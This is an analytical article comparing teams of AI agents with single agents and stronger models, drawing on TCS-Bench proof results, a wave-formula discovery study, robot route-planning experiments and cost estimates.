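At STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, 97% of authors who answered a survey found the tool's feedback helpful, according to *Fixing Science with AI*. One said it had found a simple bug that the authors had missed for months and that made a proof "entirely incorrect". But Torres also mentions users whose correct proofs the tool challenged. False alarms take up the expert time that the tool is meant to save, because somebody has to work out why each objection is wrong.

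In the pilots, the comments went to authors and were not part of peer review, but that may change. Google DeepMind and the publisher Springer Nature are developing a tool for peer reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026). 冯 (2026), in *AI同行评审即将登场*, reports that the tool draws on Google's experience with Deep Review and is meant to give reviewers more time for questions that need scientific judgement.

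### When nobody steers

In May, Google's agents built an operating system from a single prompt, and nobody corrected them. Google calls this "fire-and-forget", but expects that people will always need to supervise some projects, because specifications are vague and some difficulties become obvious only partway through the work.

In the libgav1 translation, for example, the agents' first version was slow but passed every comparison. If Google had required only identical pictures, the agents could have stopped at that version.

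People still do a lot of work in a single-prompt project, before and after the run. Google's engineers wrote the prompts that organise the team and realised that an early run had finished too quickly. *Google's AI writes a math proof as encryption rumors spread* (Linford, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematics, in which Google published a proof about factoring whole numbers that agents had written after one human prompt. It is unclear whether the agents worked as a /teamwork team, but anyone can check the proof.

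Checking may be harder for someone who took no part in the work. The CUHK researchers knew from months of exchanges which regions of their problem had been difficult, and could look there first. A programmer who receives a finished operating system in the morning lacks that knowledge and may be tempted to run it, see that it works, and move on. In May, Google asked whether handing over whole projects would lead developers to test and verify their code less, and how to avoid that, but did not offer an answer.

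## Does a team do better than a single agent or a stronger model?

A team usually beats the same model working alone, but a stronger model can sometimes do about as well without a team. The main evidence comes from TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from papers at FOCS, STOC and SODA, three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. For each theorem, a model receives the background it needs and must write a complete proof. Lin and colleagues tested Stellar Colosseum, the harness behind the Long Proof pattern, with two Gemini models and compared it to three models working alone.

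| Set-up | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think alone | 52.0% | 156 |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% | 204 |
| Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 162 |
| Harness with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% | 165 |
| Choosing between the two harness proofs | 71.0% | 213 |
| Solved by at least one of the two harness runs | 77.3% | 232 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 162 of 300 problems with the harness, up from 91 without it. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, which spends much longer exploring ideas before it answers, solved 156 by itself. The six-problem difference is too small to show that agents with separate jobs do better than one model with more time to think. Lin and colleagues give no score for Gemini 3.7 Flash alone, so it is unclear how much the harness helped that model.

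GPT-5.6 Pro, from OpenAI, did better alone than either Gemini model did in the harness. The Gemini models overtook it only when Lin and colleagues combined two full runs, which put them nine problems ahead. If the two set-ups had different outcomes on about 60 problems, chance alone would put one of them at least nine ahead about 30% of the time.

The harness can work with any model, so an obvious next test is to run it with GPT-5.6 Pro. Lin and colleagues don't report doing this, and a strong model may gain less from a team than a weak one does.

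### How reliable are the grades?

An automated grader scored each proof by comparing it with the theorem's published proof. Its developers had tuned its instructions on 100 other expert-labelled proofs, and it graded more than 90% of those correctly. It is probably a little less accurate on new proofs, because the developers measured its accuracy on the proofs they used for tuning.

At 90% accuracy, the grader would get about 30 of the 300 grades in each row wrong. If it were equally likely to pass a wrong proof and fail a correct one, these errors would make the gaps between set-ups look smaller than they are. In that case, the harness would have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score from about 25% to 55%.

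But the grading mistakes may favour the harness. AI reviewers have already checked its proofs many times, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that language models miss, and the grader may miss them too. The published proof helps the grader less when a candidate proof uses a different method. Experts could test for this bias by regrading a few dozen of the harness's proofs.

### What a second model adds

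The two harness runs solved 162 and 165 problems, and together they solved 232 different problems. Both runs therefore solved 95 of the same problems (162 + 165 − 232 = 95).

| | Flash run succeeded | Flash run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro run succeeded** | 95 | 67 |
| **Pro run failed** | 70 | 68 |

If success in the two runs were independent, they would have had about 89 solved problems in common (54% of 55% of 300). The actual number is only slightly higher. This is surprising, because both models should tend to fail on the harder theorems. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 51% of the problems that the Pro run failed, almost as high as its 55% overall.

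One explanation is that the two models are good at different kinds of proof, which would be a strong reason to use both. Another is that success depends heavily on luck, such as whether a good strategy survives the merging of candidates, in which case running the same model twice might help nearly as much. A second run with either model would help separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues don't report one.

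A second proof helps only if the system can choose the correct one. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash write eight separate critiques of the Pro run's proof. If at least five judged it correct, the system submitted that proof. Otherwise, it submitted the Flash run's proof without critiquing it. The benchmark's grader had no part in the choice.

This rule accepts a proof despite up to three objections, whereas the harness's own final review rejects a proof for one fatal fault. The difference makes sense because rejecting a proof here means submitting another that is wrong 45% of the time, so a false alarm could easily replace a correct proof with a wrong one.

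The choice mattered for the 137 problems that only one run had solved. The rule picked the correct proof for 118 of them (86%), while choosing at random would have been right for about 68. When Lin and colleagues used only the Pro run's own verifier to choose, the overall score was 64.7%, which means about 99 of the 137 choices were correct.

The Pro run's verifier probably did worse because the harness had already revised the proofs in response to its objections, so its approval added little new information. Gemini 3.7 Flash had not taken part in writing the proofs, but it is also a newer model and had eight chances to spot a fault, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from using a different model.

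### More organisation or more computing?

The harness uses far more compute than a single model answer. With the merging trees it used on TCS-Bench, a proof with five sections would need more than 500 model calls, even if no step had to be repeated.

A fair test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same amount of computing without the harness. If it had a 30.3% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, there would be a 51% chance of at least one correct proof in two attempts and a 66% chance in three. The real figures would be lower because some problems are much harder than others, and something would still have to pick out the correct proof. But with hundreds of attempts available, repetition alone might close much of the gap.

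Lin and colleagues raise the same issue when they discuss a future version that would automatically choose where to use more computing. They say that only a comparison at equal computing could show whether any gain came from allocating computing better or from using more of it. Their current results don't include that comparison. Pappu and colleagues did make one with their team of three older models, and the team kept a lead of eight percentage points.

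Lin and colleagues also didn't test the harness by removing one part at a time, except on Codeforces, where they switched off the tool that runs the code. It is unclear whether the readiness gate, the reviewers, the merging tree and the knowledge directory are all worth including. Cornelißen doesn't mention any single-agent attempt at the large software translations announced in November.

### A formula for water waves

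Some of the clearest examples of how a lone agent fails come from physics. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) asked agents to find a formula for how strongly waves on deep water interact. A program could calculate the exact answer for any permitted set of wave frequencies, so the agents could test any number of guesses.

The problem is difficult because the formula changes from one range of frequencies to another. The distance between two numbers is a simple example, since it is *x* − *y* when *x* is larger and *y* − *x* when *y* is larger. An agent that tried only cases with a larger *x* would find half of the formula and might treat it as complete.

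Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could find a formula that the group knew but had not yet published. None of six single agents found the complete version without a hint, but two teams of one lead agent and two researcher agents did. Each lead gave its researchers different tasks, then tested their formula in ranges they had not used to derive it.

One of the single agents came close to the correct formula, but its version squared negative terms instead of counting them as zero. For example, it turned 10 − 12 into 4. The agent missed the error because it had tested its formula only in ranges where both formulas give the same result.

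The same six agents also tried the problem with a true hint (that a different polynomial applies in each range) and advice to test both sides of every boundary. Four of them found the complete formula. A little expert guidance helped single agents solve a problem that only the teams had solved without it.

Zhou and colleagues then compared four set-ups on a harder case with six waves, for which no explicit formula was known.

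| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent | A valid expression, but not the explicit formula requested |
| Lead and one researcher | Formulas for two ranges, which failed all 30 tests in a third |
| Lead and two researchers | A complete formula |
| Lead, two researchers and a verifier | A complete formula |

The single agent tested its formula at only seven points, none near a boundary, so the tests revealed little about where the formula had to change. In the largest team, the verifier rejected a wrong correction in round 5 and found another failure in round 7. The team then revised the formula, and it passed in round 8.

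The verifier helped that team, but the team without one also succeeded. The lead in the largest team had instructions to leave the checking to the verifier but ran 5,733 tests itself, which makes the verifier's contribution even harder to measure. Zhou and colleagues let the teams use more computing and ran each set-up only once, so one lucky or unlucky run could have changed the ranking. The new formula has passed 140 exact tests across 58 ranges but remains unproven.

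### Robots that must not collide

In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) ran each set-up many more times on a simpler task, in which nine robots on a 16 × 16 grid had to reach their goals without hitting walls or one another. All the agents used GPT-OSS-120B, a model from 2025 that anyone can download.

A single agent planned routes for all nine robots, while each agent in a team of three planned routes for three. A program scored the team's proposals, and a coordinator accepted the best one in each round. When the program detected a collision between different agents' robots, it notified both agents, and each could then see the route of the other's robot involved in the collision.

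The target was a collision-free plan with a total travel time within nine steps of the best possible. The team met it in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 32 for the single agent and 31 for three single agents working in parallel. Ilin and Richtárik then combined their two maps into a building with two floors and 18 robots. A team of six met the targets for both floors in 19 of 20 runs, a single agent in 9, and six single agents in parallel in 16. The team's median search took about 10 minutes, half as long as the single agent's.

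The team did better in this larger test. Robots on different floors could never meet, so Ilin and Richtárik built the team's results by pairing recorded runs from the two maps. The single agent had to handle both floors in one prompt. If two single agents had each taken one floor and kept their earlier success rate, they would have met both targets in about 13 of 20 runs. Separating the floors could explain a good part of the team's lead over one agent.

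The gap between 19 and 16 successes could easily be luck. The team's final plans were also better than those of the six parallel agents, and that difference is probably too large to be luck. These results come from one older model on two small maps, and ordinary route-planning software can solve the task exactly.

When the agents learned nothing about one another's robots, only 2 of 20 runs on the separate maps ended with every robot delivered and no collisions. This may be the most useful result for designing a team. In many of the failures, the agents had found short routes for their own robots and saw nothing left to improve, even though those robots were colliding with other agents' robots. Dividing the work this way was much worse than giving it all to one agent.

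### Why /boost works in sequence

Google lists uses for /boost, the lighter alternative to /teamwork, such as difficult refactoring, algorithms, tracing a fault to its cause, and race conditions (bugs that depend on which of several tasks finishes first).

In the past runs that Google studied for /boost, working in sequence did better than using parallel agents on tightly coupled code, though Cornelißen's account gives no figures.

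Suppose two agents change the bicycle shop's program at the same time. One makes the Dates module return hours so that the shop can offer half-day rentals. The other adds a weekly discount to Invoices, which still counts in days. Each change may pass its own tests, but together they would charge a customer 24 days for a one-day rental. A single agent making both changes in sequence could see, before writing the discount, that Dates now returns hours.

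Past runs are weaker evidence than an experiment because people may have given parallel agents the harder jobs. The finding is also only about agents that divide one job. It doesn't count against having several agents each attempt the whole job, which is how the second harness run helped on TCS-Bench.

Ilin and Richtárik originally wanted to study software, but they concluded that strong coupling between parts assigned to different agents appears mainly in large systems, because good design keeps modules separate. A well-organised program should therefore suit a team better than a poorly organised one of the same size.

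### Will models absorb the harness?

Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, expects most of the advantage of building a harness to disappear. In *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a Sequoia Capital podcast recorded shortly after Google's I/O conference in May, he predicted that models would do much of this work themselves within about 12 months.

Kilpatrick argues that a "model" is already more than a trained neural network, because providers now supply it with search, code execution and other tools, many of which began as separate software. Useful parts of today's harnesses would also become part of the model. He still sees a place for outside software when people want something different from the built-in version, such as another search provider.

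The interviewer objected that companies build their own harnesses to avoid dependence on one model provider. Kilpatrick replied that a truly general model should work with any harness, and proposed a benchmark to measure how well models do this.

TCS-Bench offers some support for the prediction, since Deep Think came within six problems of the harness running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lin and colleagues also suggest moving more of the harness into the model by training the model on records of successful and failed runs. The model might then choose better strategies from the start. The hard part would be working out which of the many steps in a successful run had helped.

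But if a provider runs a team of agents internally and calls the whole system a model, the team still exists and somebody still pays for its computing. A better model should need fewer corrections, but its users would still want external checks, such as a compiler, Lean or a protected test suite.

The strongest models haven't made teams unnecessary so far. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which would cost several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, according to an outside estimate. The paper mentions no single-agent run, so one agent with more time might also have found the proof, but OpenAI evidently thought a team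 was worth using.

### When a team is worth its cost

Even a small team can cost noticeably more than a single agent. On the first robot map, a team run cost 23 cents and a single-agent run cost 16. Combined with the success rates from both maps, these costs come to about 24 cents per success for the team and 20 for the single agent. Anyone who could recognise a good plan and didn't mind waiting would spend less by rerunning the single agent until it succeeded.

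One agent with a strong model and a separate check is the sensible choice for most everyday programming and for tightly coupled code, where a team would put much of its effort into keeping the parts consistent. A hint from an expert is also worth trying before a team, since it may take only a few minutes.

A team makes more sense for a large translation such as Zircon, which has many parts and ready-made tests. Parallel agents can save weeks, which may be worth far more than the extra computing costs. Google's agents built an operating system in May for $917, so even several failed attempts at a project of that size could be affordable.

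A team can also be justified for an open conjecture, because most attempts will fail but one correct proof is enough. TCS-Bench suggests that a second run has a good chance of succeeding where the first failed. The cost is easiest to justify if Lean can check the result. If experts or a laboratory have to check every candidate, fewer, better candidates may be worth more.
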